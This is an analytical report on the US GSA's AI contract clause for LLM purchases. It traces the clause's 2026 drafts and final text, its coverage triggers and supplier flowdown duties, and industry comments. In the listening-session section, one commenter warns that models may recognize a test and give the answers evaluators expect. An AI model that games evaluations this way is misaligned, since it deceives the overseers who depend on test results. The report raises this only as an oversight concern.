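# Industry Objections to the US General Services Administration's Revised AI Contract Clause

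## The clause, its versions and the firms that commented

GSAR 552.239-7001 is a standard contract clause for companies that sell AI to the US government through the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that other agencies use to buy goods and services. The clause sets out who owns the government data that a large language model (LLM) processes, what the vendor may do with the data, who may see them, and which models the vendor may use. GSA released drafts on March 6 and June 17, 2026, and a revised version took effect on October 19. Vendors objected to both drafts. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and several trade associations for federal contractors filed comments on the June draft.

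GSA took its definition of an LLM from an executive order and first used it in the March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). An LLM is a generative AI model that learns from very large and varied datasets and answers users' prompts in natural language. This includes the models behind ChatGPT but not a fraud detector that only outputs a risk score. In the clause, "Government Data" means both what the government submits to the model, such as prompts and documents, and what the model produces in response.

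### GSA's governmentwide contracts

A federal agency that needs software can run its own competition and negotiate its own contract, or it can place an order under a contract that GSA has already signed. Placing an order is usually quicker because GSA has already settled the basic terms. In *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, the Holland & Knight lawyers Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) expected the clause to apply across GSA's governmentwide contracts and named three kinds of these contracts.

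The Multiple Award Schedule, also known as the Federal Supply Schedule, works like a standing catalogue in which thousands of vendors offer products and services at agreed prices and terms. Its categories include information technology, professional services, furniture and travel. Governmentwide acquisition contracts cover information technology, and one agency manages each of them on behalf of all the others. OASIS+ is a family of contracts for services such as management consulting, engineering and logistics. Any of these contracts can involve LLMs, since a software vendor on the Schedule may sell one to an agency and a consulting firm on OASIS+ may use one to analyze an agency's files.

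GSA's terms may soon apply to more purchases. The government is rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for nearly all federal buying. The law firm Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* describes a new order of preference that pushes contracting officers toward existing governmentwide contracts. A vendor that dislikes GSA's AI terms can still sell to agencies by other routes, but agencies would find those routes less attractive.

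### How a standard clause binds a vendor

Contracting officers, who sign and manage contracts for the government, build them largely out of standard clauses, some from the FAR and some from an agency's own supplement to it. GSA's supplement is the General Services Administration Acquisition Regulation (GSAR). Each clause comes with an instruction on when to use it. Under the March draft's instruction, contracting officers "must insert" the clause in solicitations and contracts for AI capabilities, so a vendor that wanted such a contract would have had to accept the clause. When an agency placed an order, it and the vendor could agree to change certain paragraphs, including those on intellectual property and data handling, but not those on foreign AI or political neutrality.

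Schedule contracts last for many years, so GSA updates them through what it calls a refresh, a periodic revision of the Schedule's standard terms, followed by a mass modification that proposes the same change to every contract holder. According to Inside Government Contracts (2025), a blog of the law firm Covington, this keeps terms consistent among contracts signed at different times. Vendors still have to accept the modification, and GSA sets a deadline. For a change to sales reporting in early 2026, GSA first gave Schedule holders 90 days to accept, then cut that to 60.

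The company that signs with the government, called the prime contractor, often did not build the model it sells. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of Schedule vendors, pointed out in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most contractors integrate or use LLMs and do not own them. For example, a small software firm might sell an agency a document-search tool that runs on another company's model in a third company's cloud. Only the small firm has a contract with the government. If the government wants all three companies to keep its data out of model training, it has to work through the prime contractor, usually with a flowdown, which is a duty in the main contract that the prime contractor must also write into its suppliers' contracts.

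A flowdown requires a contract with the supplier, and with some models there is none. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama models, is one whose parameters, the numbers it learns in training, anyone can download. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, summarizes the October text's definitions, under which an open-weight model's training code and data remain unpublished, while the developer of a fully open model also publishes its architecture, code and datasets. A contractor can download and run either kind without dealing with the developer.

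GSA issued the October text as a class deviation, as the FedScoop reporter Will (2026) described in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. A class deviation is an approved departure from an agency's acquisition regulation that applies to a whole class of contracts before any formal rule exists. To change the regulation permanently, an agency normally publishes a proposal, takes comments and issues a final rule. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, written in January by GSA's senior procurement executive, Koses (2026), explains how the deviations work. Contracting staff may use the new language immediately and must use it from the effective date. It then stays in force until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the GSAR. For contracts already signed, the contracting officer decides whether to add the change, and the GSAR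 calls for "appropriate consideration", which in contract law means giving the vendor something of value in return.

### From the first draft to the June revision

Accounts of the clause differ on when it first appeared. Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that GSA dates the initial draft to January 2026, and Letson and colleagues also say GSA circulated a draft in January and an "informal draft" in March. But GSA's first notice for Schedule Refresh 31 announced only a plan to add language on AI to every category of the Schedule, in order to carry out two executive orders and several White House budget office memos. The notice described that language in a single item and did not reproduce it. On March 6, GSA released the nine-page text that vendors later criticized, which has "FEB 2026" in its heading. When commenters refer to a January draft, they probably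 mean this text.

GSA released the clause in March through the comment process for Schedule refreshes, outside ordinary notice-and-comment rulemaking, as Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) noted. Vendors had two weeks, until March 20, to comment on terms that GSA intended to add to all new and existing Schedule contracts through the next mass modification, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). On March 19, GSA responded to industry requests by extending the deadline to April 3 and removing the clause from Refresh 31, as Wiley reported in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). A week later, GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) listed the clause for Refresh 32.

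GSA had warned that it would consider the comments but not formally answer them, so the next draft is the best evidence of how this first round influenced it. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the main complaints about the first version were that it covered too much, did not fit the way companies license commercial AI, had unclear definitions, imposed impractical flowdowns, and demanded unbiased AI without an objective standard.

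GSA published the revised clause in the Federal Register on June 17. This time it opened a public docket and allowed nearly seven weeks for comment, until August 3. It did not commit to a next step. In the notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), GSA said it wanted feedback before future action, "e.g., deviation and/or formal rulemaking".

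The June draft differed from the March draft in four main ways, which Letson and colleagues set side by side:

- The March draft covered AI systems in general. The June draft covered only LLMs, with exceptions for LLMs inside common commercial products and for LLM features incidental to the purchase.
- The March draft banned foreign AI outright, down to individual components. The June draft replaced the ban with criteria on who controls a model and whether a foreign government could compel disclosure.
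- The government's license to use the AI system had extended to "any lawful Government purpose". The June draft limited it to the purposes and scope of the particular contract or order.
- A new term, "Background Data", protected the contractor's own content and intellectual property that a model may draw on when it answers.

Vendors had asked for these kinds of changes, but the draft also became more complicated. GSA added separate flowdown terms for four roles in the supply chain: the developer who builds an LLM, the operator who hosts it, the integrator who adapts it for a particular use, and the service provider who delivers the finished application. Letson and colleagues judged that the revision addressed some concerns but added new and more complex obligations.

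GSA put five questions to commenters:

1. Does the revised instruction on when to use the clause deal adequately with earlier concerns about its breadth?
2. Are the requirements for data ownership, data protection and contractor accountability clearly defined?
3. Are the contractor and the four supply-chain roles clearly defined, and are the flowdown paragraphs accurate?
4. Do commenters understand how to implement the flowdown clauses?
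5. Does the clause deal adequately with foreign ownership or control of LLMs, including changes to a model that could covertly affect government data or decisions while the contracting company stays the same?

Questions two to four are about whether the text is clear, not whether its demands are reasonable. The five questions do not cover the "unbiased AI principles" (the federal requirement that purchased LLMs be truthful and ideologically neutral) or whether GSA should have its own AI clause, but commenters raised both points.

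### The listening session of July 14

GSA held a three-hour public session at the George Washington University Law School in Washington and online. Laura Stanton, the acting head of the GSA division that runs its governmentwide contracts, said GSA had to protect the public's data while ensuring agencies could adopt AI "quickly and with confidence". According to Alston & Bird, GSA officials asked speakers for specific suggestions they could act on.

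FedScoop's *Despite revisions, GSA's proposed AI acquisition rule still falls short, stakeholders say* (2026) covered the speakers in most detail. Menaka Kalaskar, who leads Palantir's legal and contracting team for US government work, warned that if the major LLM developers refused GSA's terms, agencies would have to buy the most advanced systems through other contracts. Shane Shaneman, an AI strategist at Nvidia, wanted the data-handling duties to apply to the company that integrates or operates a model, so that developers of open models would not be shut out. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at the host university, supported the ban on training with government data but said that a vendor can also learn what an agency struggles with, values and may need next from how it uses a system. She thought the clause addressed this problem but did not define its limits clearly enough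 for the people who would have to apply it.

Some requests in Alston & Bird's summary were for stricter terms, not lighter ones. They included access to a model's full reasoning traces, where the draft required only summaries, and incident reports that would also cover behavior a model initiates itself. One commenter cautioned that models may recognize a test and give the answers the evaluator expects. GSA officials acknowledged at the session that the draft was not final. They said the central difficulty was deciding who is responsible for each obligation in a complicated supply chain that keeps changing.

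### Who filed comments

The docket showed five comments in early July. By the deadline, 79 commenters had written to GSA, according to Washington Technology's *Palantir calls on GSA to withdraw draft AI acquisition rule*. They included technology companies, trade associations, law firms and civil liberties groups.

*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) singles out Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies that commented. Their businesses give them different stakes in the clause. Nvidia makes AI chips and publishes open models. Palantir is a platform provider, meaning its software gives customers access to AI models made by others. Smaller contractors, including AEM Corporation, also commented. The law firm Sheppard Mullin sent its own letter, while Freshfields wrote on behalf of Palantir.

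The 79 comments represent many more than 79 organizations because some came from trade associations. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement told GSA that its members account for a significant share of all sales through GSA contracts. BSA, which represents software companies, has Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and IBM among its members. The comments are also not all independent, since Microsoft's views reached GSA at least twice, in its own letter and through BSA.

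Several associations approved of the revised clause but asked for further changes. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents app developers, welcomed the narrower scope. The Professional Services Council (PSC), whose members sell services to the government, liked the narrower license and the softer approach to foreign ownership. But it also called the flowdown duties for developers of open-weight models unworkable and asked GSA to phase in the clause (PSC, 2026). The council's public statement the next day began "GSA listened, and it shows" (PSC, 2026).

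The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Upturn filed a joint comment. These groups have no contracts to protect, and they wanted many of the data safeguards that some vendors resisted. EPIC (2026) credited GSA with substantial improvements since the first version, including new protections for government data and privacy. The coalition mainly asked GSA to remove the unbiased AI principles, which it considered ill-defined. The Information Technology Industry Council, an industry association, made the same request.

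Press coverage gives only a partial picture of the comments. The fullest review is by Nextgov/FCW, whose findings Washington Technology published. Its reporter read a dozen letters, about 15 percent of the total. The article identifies eight commenters: five trade associations, the law firm Sheppard Mullin, AEM and Palantir. Of these, only Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the clause; the others asked for revisions. This is decent evidence about the large associations, which were the most likely to be reading the draft for hundreds of members, but weaker evidence about the other 67 letters, because a reporter choosing a dozen will tend to pick well-known names. Some of those seeking revisions still had serious objections. The Information Technology Industry Council wanted one of the clause's most prominent requirements removed entirely, and the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement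 thought the clause as drafted could have a "chilling effect" on contractors' use of AI.

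## Which purchases the clause covers

GSA's first question to commenters in June was which purchases the clause should cover. Each version had its own trigger, the test a contracting officer uses to decide when to insert the clause. The trigger changed more between versions than almost any other part of the text, and some changes went against what vendors had requested.

### From AI capabilities to government data

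The March draft's instruction covered any contract "for Artificial Intelligence capabilities". GSA did not define "capabilities", but it defined "AI system" using the definition in the Advancing American AI Act, a 2022 law on the federal government's own use of AI. Under that law, an AI system is any software that works wholly or partly through machine learning or other forms of AI. The draft therefore covered fraud detectors and image classifiers as well as chatbots. The law makes one exception, for common commercial products with embedded AI, and gives word processors and map navigation systems as examples.

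The duties in the March draft were broader than the instruction. A contractor was responsible for another company's AI system if it was "providing or using" that system to perform the contract. It also had to disclose every AI system used in the work within 30 days of award. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* concluded that the clause covered both AI that a vendor provides to the government and AI it uses to do its job. An engineering firm hired to inspect bridges, for example, would have had to list the image-recognition software its staff ran on their photographs. The words "for Artificial Intelligence capabilities" would have excluded few Schedule vendors, because GSA planned to add the clause to all Schedule contracts.

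The June draft tied the trigger to data. Contracting officers had to insert the clause "when Government data will be processed by a LLM", including in contracts for commercial products and services. There were two exceptions:

- The LLM is "embedded in a common commercial product". GSA kept the law's two examples, the word processor and the map navigation system.
- The LLM's functionality is "incidental to the primary purpose of the core requirement being procured".

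The revised clause was narrower than the March draft for anyone selling AI other than LLMs. It was less clear whether the clause covered contractors that only use an LLM in their own offices, which the law firm Jones Walker called the "sleeper issue" of the draft. A company selling sensors, IT services or professional services may use another firm's LLM to help prepare what it delivers. If government data flow through that tool, the clause might apply to a contract that has nothing to do with AI.

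### Objections to the June wording

PSC asked GSA to clarify the scope further, and the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement examined the trigger almost word by word, starting with "processed by". An LLM product usually runs in several steps. Other software may extract the text of a scanned form, clean it up and look for related documents before anything reaches the model. The draft did not specify whether these steps counted. The Coalition proposed counting only data submitted directly to the model's inference engine, the part that computes the answers.

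BSA's *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration's Request for Comment* (2026) raised a similar problem with the definition of an LLM system, which included the knowledge bases, retrieval mechanisms and monitoring systems around the model. BSA warned that the clause could cover a general-purpose search tool just because an LLM uses its results.

The wording was ambiguous, but this would seldom affect whether a contract needs the clause. If a product eventually sends an agency's forms to a model, the clause applies on either reading. The reading matters more for how much of the surrounding software must meet the clause's terms. A narrow reading would leave the forms less protected, since that software also holds copies that a vendor could leak or reuse.

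The Coalition's second complaint was that "incidental" had no objective test. It expected contracting officers to insert the clause as a precaution in doubtful cases. The risk was greatest in indefinite-delivery contracts, umbrella agreements under which agencies place orders later, because at signing nobody knows which orders will involve an LLM. The clause would then cover contractors whose employees only used an LLM to draft, summarize, do research or write code. The Coalition asked GSA to require officers, before inserting the clause, to document a finding that an LLM will process government data. It also wanted a clear exemption for AI tools that a contractor uses to produce a professional services deliverable, as long as the contract does not call for an AI-enabled product and the government has not specified the tool.

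The prediction about officers is plausible, because an officer who omits the clause may be blamed if data leaks, while the vendor bears most of the cost of an unnecessary clause. But inserting the clause would not have been enough to make it apply. As the Association for Competitive Technology (ACT) pointed out, the clause's opening section repeated the trigger and both exceptions, so it would have imposed no duties under a contract that involved no LLM. The harm would have fallen on vendors whose use of an LLM was arguably incidental. They would have had to decide for themselves whether it was, and would have been in breach if they guessed wrong.

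The exception for common commercial products drew the most varied criticism. The Coalition noted that many products do not contain a model but call one over an application programming interface (API), a connection through which one program sends requests to another. Read literally, the word "embedded" in the exception would exclude those products, and might exclude even GSA's own example, a word processor, if its assistant runs on a remote server. An officer would probably read the word more generously. The Coalition also claimed that these products present the same risk as those with a model built in. That is not always true, because a model that runs on the agency's own computers can keep the data there, whereas an API call may send them to another company.

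The Coalition's question about the word "common" is harder to answer. GSA's examples suggest that the word refers to consumer software, but the Coalition could not tell whether it also covers large business platforms with AI assistants, or when a new tool becomes common.

BSA objected to the exception for incidental functionality because it depended on the purpose of the purchase, which can have several parts and change over time. It preferred a test based on the nature of the product. Its example was a work-management platform with AI features that prioritize tasks or automate workflows. The platform still does what the contract requires if a customer switches those features off. BSA has a point about predictability. The June draft might exempt one agency's purchase of the platform to track projects but cover another's purchase of it to summarize case files, although employees at both agencies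 can paste the same kinds of documents into it.

The solution that BSA and the Coalition proposed is much less convincing. They wanted to replace "common commercial product" with the FAR's definition of a commercial product, which covers products of a type that the general public or private organizations customarily use and that vendors have sold or offered to the public. BSA also wanted to add commercial services, giving cloud services and software applications as examples. Agencies buy most of their LLMs as commercial software or cloud services, so the exception would have removed most of the purchases the clause was meant to cover. It would also have contradicted the June instruction, which expressly included commercial products and services.

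ACT raised the opposite problem, that popular LLMs might become common commercial products. It cited a Federal Reserve note reporting a survey estimate that about 54 percent of the US labor force works at firms that use LLMs. On that reading, ChatGPT could be exempt while the clause would cover a specialist model for health or finance, perhaps from one of ACT's members. GSA almost certainly did not intend this, because its two examples are products that people buy mainly for something other than an LLM, and a chatbot is little more than a way to use one. Still, the quoted wording did not limit the exception to such products, so a vendor with a popular chatbot would have had a reason to try to claim the exception.

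ACT wanted the clause's application to depend on the amount and type of government data that an agency intends to put into the LLM. This test comes closest to the risk GSA was trying to control, but it would be difficult to apply when the contract is signed, because the agency would have to predict what its employees will type. For example, employees may end up using a tool bought for press releases to process personnel files.

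### The October test

GSA revised the clause so that its coverage depends on what the government buys. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause applies when two conditions are met. First, the government is buying an LLM, a generative assistant, a chatbot, an agentic system (one that carries out tasks with some independence), an LLM-enabled document or productivity tool, or a similar system in which the LLM is a "material feature". Second, Government Data go into the LLM or come out of it.

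The October text is also "self-deleting", meaning that it stays in the contract but has no effect in circumstances that it names, so nobody has to amend the contract to remove it. Wiley gives two such circumstances. The first is when LLM use is limited to the contractor's internal systems. The second is when the product has LLM functions, but the contract does not require them, the government does not access them, and they do not process Government Data. Will reports that the internal-use exception does not cover tools that the contractor delivers to the government or lets the government access, and that the contracting officer can still decide that the clause applies.

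The table below applies the three versions of the clause to three invented purchases, all under Schedule contracts. In one, a consultant pastes agency files into a chatbot through the firm's own account and delivers only the finished report. In the other two, agency employees use the software on government documents.

| Purchase | March draft | June draft | October text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A consultant drafts a report with a chatbot | Yes, once the clause is in the consultant's contract, because its duties extend to AI used in performance | Unclear. An LLM processes government data, but the officer may consider it incidental to the report | No, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise |
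| An agency buys a word processor with a built-in assistant | Probably not, because the definition of an AI system leaves out common commercial products | No. The word processor is GSA's own example of an exception | Yes, as an LLM-enabled document tool |
| An agency buys a chatbot | Yes | Yes, unless the chatbot counts as a common commercial product | Yes. The text names chatbots |

The October text is narrower than the June draft for the consultant. It largely adopts the exemption that the Coalition proposed, and it replaces a judgment about what is incidental with facts that are easier to check, such as whether the agency can log in to the tool. But it weakens data protection. If an agency employee and a consultant paste the same confidential file into the same chatbot, the clause restricts what the vendor may do with the file only in the employee's case. Other confidentiality terms in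 the consulting contract may help. The contracting officer can also bring the consultant's tool under the clause, but is unlikely to do so without knowing about the tool.

The October text is wider for the word processor. The Coalition and BSA had asked GSA to exempt more commercial software, but GSA instead named document and productivity tools among the products the clause covers. The clause deletes itself in two circumstances, neither of which depends on whether a product is common or commercial. GSA's choice makes sense if the aim is to protect data. When an assistant in a word processor summarizes a draft budget, it sends the text to a model just as a chatbot would, and the product's popularity does not reduce the risk. The change also removes the oddity that ACT had noticed, because the same test now applies to a well-known chatbot and a specialist model.

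BSA got part of what it wanted, because the clause determines which products are covered by the nature of the product, but BSA had hoped that such a test would exempt more software. A work-management platform could also fall outside the clause if the contract does not require the AI features and the agency keeps them switched off. An agency could therefore buy from a vendor unwilling to accept the clause, but it would have to go without the LLM.

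"Material feature" may cause some of the same arguments as "incidental" did. Chatbots and writing assistants are on the list, so nobody needs to debate them. But a mapping program with an LLM-based help box is not obviously a productivity tool, and officers could disagree about whether the help box is material.

ACT also asked what happens when a vendor adds an LLM to a product partway through a contract. Software companies release features gradually, and an experimental feature can become central to a product within a year or two. ACT could not tell from the June draft whether the clause would start to apply during the contract or only when the parties extended the contract. The self-deleting design suggests that a clause already in the contract would take effect once the LLM became a material feature and agency employees began to use it on government data. A contract signed without the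 clause would need a modification first. GSA planned to include the clause in Schedule Refresh 34, scheduled for November 6, so some Schedule vendors may have it in their contracts before their products have any LLM features.

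## Who in the supply chain must comply

When an agency uses an LLM product, its data may pass through several companies' computers, but only the prime contractor has a contract with the government. GSA tried a different way to bind the other companies in each version of the clause. Washington Technology reported that industry groups at the July listening session widely urged GSA to modify the June draft's flowdown duties.

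### The March draft's "Service Provider"

Under the March draft, a company that was not a party to the contract counted as a "Service Provider" if it supplied, ran or licensed an AI system, whether "directly or indirectly". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Response to Proposed GSAR Clause* called this definition overly broad. Because of the word "indirectly", the definition could include a developer that had licensed its model to a cloud company, which then sold access to the prime contractor.

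Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* pointed out that the prime contractor was responsible for each service provider's compliance with the entire clause. Many paragraphs imposed duties on both the contractor and the service provider, such as restricting human review of government data, keeping the data separate from other customers' data, and deleting it at the end of the contract.

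But the service provider had not signed the contract, and GSA supplied no flowdown terms for the prime contractor to pass on, so the prime contractor would have had to write and negotiate its own. It also had to give the contracting officer 30 days' notice before adding a service provider. The draft required this notice to "ensure" that the new provider adhered to the clause, although a notice cannot ensure compliance. The agency and the prime contractor could not negotiate the responsibility away in an order, because it was not in the paragraphs they could revise.

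### Four roles in the June draft

GSA replaced the single category with four roles: LLM developer, system operator, system integrator and service provider. Letson and colleagues explain that GSA defined them by reference to categories in the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each role had its own flowdown clause, made up of paragraphs from the main clause. The prime contractor had to pass the matching clause to any subcontractor or service provider that performed the role, and a company with two roles would receive two clauses. Letson and colleagues noted that these terms could apply to companies that had never thought of themselves as government contractors.

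BSA considered the roles a meaningful improvement but noticed that the flowdown paragraph did not refer to the clause's exceptions for common commercial products and incidental functions. Those exceptions determined whether the clause covered the prime contractor, but a supplier might have had to accept the terms even if its own product would have qualified for one. This flaw looks like a drafting oversight, and it would have mattered only when a supplier's product qualified and the contract as a whole did not.

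### Due diligence, attestations and the 72-hour notice

The June draft also required the prime contractor to "exercise due diligence in selecting and overseeing" the companies in the four roles. Due diligence usually means checking a supplier before relying on it. Here it also meant watching the supplier during the contract. The draft gave two ways to demonstrate it:

- The prime contractor could flow down the applicable requirements to the supplier.
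- It could obtain an attestation, in which someone with authority to represent the supplier confirms that the supplier has implemented the requirements.

A flowdown commits the supplier to future conduct and can be enforced by the prime contractor, while an attestation only describes what the supplier has already done. Letson and colleagues saw attestations as a practical alternative in some circumstances but warned that the prime contractor would be relying heavily on another company's word.

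Also, an attestation probably would not have been enough. The flowdown paragraph stated that the contractor "must extend" the terms to its suppliers and made no exception for those that attest. The draft also prohibited the contractor from transferring government data to any party without an "appropriate extension (flowdown) of applicable requirements". A contractor with an attestation but no flowdown could have satisfied the due diligence paragraph and still breached both of these provisions.

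BSA asked GSA for a standard attestation form and a definition of who has authority to sign it. It also wanted GSA to specify how often a contractor must demonstrate compliance, since a developer may change its systems many times during a contract. GSA could have met all these requests without weakening the clause.

Finally, the prime contractor had 72 hours to tell the contracting officer about "any known non-adherence" to the clause, in addition to a separate 72-hour deadline for reporting security incidents. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected that, read literally, the duty covered every minor departure from every paragraph, including administrative ones. A contractor that filed a disclosure a day late would have had to file a second notice about the delay. The Coalition proposed limiting the duty to failures that put the security, integrity or confidentiality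 of government data at risk, and BSA made a similar request. They were right, because officers who receive many trivial notices are more likely to miss a serious one.

### An invented case: a document-analysis tool

Suppose an agency that investigates workplace accidents buys a tool from a platform provider to analyze case files. An employee uploads a file and asks which witnesses mentioned a faulty machine. The provider's software extracts the text, selects the relevant passages and sends them, with the question, to a model that another company developed and hosts. The developer rents its servers from a cloud company.

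The platform provider is the prime contractor, so the main clause binds it directly. The developer has two of the June roles because it built the model and operates it. The cloud company's position is unclear. If renting out servers counts as operating the LLM, the company has a role and must receive a flowdown clause. If not, it has no role, and BSA pointed out that the draft allowed only companies in the four roles to receive and process government data. In that case, the developer could not lawfully keep the passages on its rented servers.

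Under the June draft, the contract would go as follows:

1. The platform provider signs and takes on every duty in the main clause, which overrides any conflicting terms in its own standard agreement.
2. It asks the developer to add two flowdown clauses to the agreement between them. The developer wrote that agreement, which covers all of the platform provider's customers and is older than the government contract.
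3. The developer may accept the clauses. It may also decline them but sign an attestation, or refuse to do either.
4. If the developer refuses both, the platform provider has neither of the listed proofs of due diligence, and sending it the files appears to breach the ban on transfers without a flowdown. The platform provider can switch to another model or ask to end the contract. If it carries on, it knows that it is not complying and has 72 hours to tell the contracting officer.
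5. If the developer accepts, the work begins. By default, the platform provider has 120 days from the start of work to disclose the LLMs it uses and the companies in each role.
6. Months later, one of the developer's employees reads passages from the accident files while checking for misuse of the model. The draft restricts this kind of access. The platform provider must report it if it finds out, but it cannot see inside the developer's systems and may never know.

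The next table lists some of the June duties in this case and how far the platform provider could fulfill them by itself.

| Duty in the June draft | Who has to act | What the platform provider can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the LLMs and the companies in each role | Platform provider | Nearly all of it, though it depends on the developer to name the developer's own suppliers |
| Keep partisan judgments out of the system prompts, the standing instructions to the model | Platform provider | All of it, if it writes the prompts |
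| Keep government data out of model training | Platform provider and developer | Control its own copies |
| Prevent staff from viewing government data | Platform provider, developer and perhaps the cloud company | Restrict its own staff |
| Delete all copies when the contract ends | All three companies | Delete its own copies and ask the others to do the same |
| Provide documents on how the model reaches its answers | Developer | Pass on what the developer has published |

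### Duties beyond the prime contractor's control

Palantir, whose business resembles that of the platform provider in this case, objected to having to meet standards for models it does not control. Washington Technology reported that Palantir warned in its comment that the clause would probably prevent it from selling agencies the AI products they need through GSA contracts. A platform that offers models from several developers has to get each developer's agreement, and the agency may be the one choosing among the models.

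But a platform provider with several models, unlike a firm that has built its product around one, can still offer the agency the models whose developers accept the terms. Palantir's prediction therefore depends on how many leading developers would refuse. According to FedScoop, Palantir's representative mentioned refusal only as a possibility at the July session.

The Coalition told GSA that major LLM providers sell on standard terms they do not negotiate and do not write attestations for each customer's contracts. BSA agreed and called the duties "flow ups", because the prime contractor would be trying to impose terms on the company it depends on. An ordinary subcontractor joins a government project to do a particular task and expects government terms, but a software company usually has a general agreement with a developer that is not tied to any one government contract. Jenner & Block added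 that some AI providers may not know they are supporting a federal contract.

Neither association documented a refusal, but their account is credible, especially for small contractors. BSA's members include OpenAI and Microsoft, which know what terms they accept from customers. Their membership also weakens the argument that compliance is impossible, because developers can reverse a refusal that a small reseller cannot. If the same terms applied throughout GSA's contracts, some developers might decide that the government's business was worth the trouble. Letson and colleagues expected prime contractors to work only with companies that accepted the flowdowns.

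BSA also cited section 1824 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which restricts the clauses the Defense Department may require in subcontracts for commercial products and services. The department must first publish a list of permitted clauses. The law does not bind GSA, but defense agencies place many orders under GSA's contracts. If the list omitted the AI flowdowns, a vendor might have to impose them on a developer for a civilian agency's order but not for a defense agency's order under the same contract. BSA's warning was reasonable, although the conflict depended on a list that did not yet exist.

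### Who should bear the risk

The Coalition's main proposed remedy was a safe harbor that would protect the prime contractor from liability when an LLM provider caused a breach by refusing to change its standard terms, disclose proprietary information or otherwise cooperate. The contractor would only have to make commercially reasonable efforts to get the information or commitments it needed from a provider.

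This proposal is flawed because the agency has a contract only with the prime contractor. If the developer in the invented case trains a new model on the accident files, the agency cannot sue it for breach of contract. The agency can hold the platform provider responsible, and the provider can then try to recover its losses from the developer. The provider also chose the developer and may have been able to choose another. Under the safe harbor, the provider would have a better excuse if its developer had promised less. It could send the files to a developer that had refused to rule out training on them, and nobody would be liable to the agency under the contract.

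The safe harbor makes more sense for duties to provide information. The June draft required documents on how the model makes decisions and how its developer tests for bias. A platform provider often does not have these documents and cannot get them. Without them, the agency knows less about the model than it would like, but its data is no less safe. GSA could have excused contractors from supplying information they could not obtain, while still forbidding them to send agency data to a company that had not agreed to protect it.

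The Coalition and BSA also wanted to let contractors rely on documents that providers already publish. These include SOC 2 reports, in which outside auditors assess a company's security controls, and authorization packages from FedRAMP, the government's security program for cloud services. Under BSA's proposal, a contractor could rely on these documents unless the contractor actually knew of a violation. This would avoid much duplicated work on general security. But a SOC 2 report does not normally show that a developer keeps one agency's files out of training. The developer's terms of service may promise this, but BSA's proposal would also need to stop the developer from withdrawing the promise during the contract.

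The Coalition also proposed that GSA itself negotiate terms with the leading LLM companies and publish a list of those that had accepted. Contractors would choose from the list instead of each having to obtain the same promises. This was probably the best of the proposals, because GSA has far more bargaining power than most of its vendors, though new models and smaller developers might have to wait for GSA to reach them.

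BSA and Nvidia disagreed about which companies should have the duties. BSA wanted the clause to cover only LLM developers and to replace mandatory flowdowns with disclosure of the models in use. Disclosure would let the agency know who receives its files but would not bind the recipients to anything. At the July session, Nvidia had asked for integrators and operators to have the data-handling duties instead. "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," its chief external affairs officer, Bruce Andrews, wrote in a comment that Will quotes. Nvidia's principle is better for data protection, because only a company that receives the accident files can leak them, and that may be a platform provider that stores them rather than the model's developer.

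### Subcontractors in the October text

GSA largely adopted Nvidia's principle. The October text no longer defines the four roles. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the text defines a subcontractor as any firm that is a supplier for the contract, directly or through another subcontractor, and "processes, transmits, or handles Government Data". The prime contractor must flow the clause down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor an LLM that processes those data as part of the purchase. These activities resemble those of the June roles, but building a model is no longer enough to bring a company under the clause.

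Will reports that the prime contractor is still responsible for implementing the clause but now has to use "best efforts" in vetting its AI subcontractors. This is less of a concession than the Coalition wanted. Lawyers often treat "best efforts" as more demanding than "commercially reasonable efforts", though US courts do not agree on how much more. The standard also applies only to vetting, so a contractor that chose its developer carefully may still have to answer to the agency if the developer misuses the data. The Coalition's safe harbor could have excused that contractor.

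GSA accepted most of the criticism of the 72-hour notice, which now covers only a "material violation" of the clause, but it kept attestations. According to Wiley's summary, the contractor demonstrates compliance through flowdowns, subcontractor attestations "and" documented due diligence efforts. If GSA requires all three, contractors have more paperwork than in June, when either a flowdown or an attestation satisfied the due diligence paragraph. If any one is enough, a contractor whose developer refused to sign anything could rely on a record of its own due diligence, which would leave the agency with little protection.

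In the invented case, the October text changes less than the removal of the roles might suggest. The clause applies because the agency is buying an LLM-enabled document tool. The developer receives passages from the accident files and operates the model that processes them, so it is a subcontractor and the platform provider must pass the clause on to it. If the developer refuses, the platform provider must still find another model or give up the sale, unless documented efforts are enough. If the developer accepts and one of its employees later reads the files, the platform provider must report the violation only if it is material and the provider knows about it.

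The cloud company's position is better. The October text lets firms that provide hosting, technical support, security or maintenance access government data, but "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. This solves the problem BSA found in the closed list of roles. The cloud company fits the definition of a subcontractor because it handles government data, but whether the flowdown applies to it depends on whether renting out servers counts as deploying or operating an LLM.

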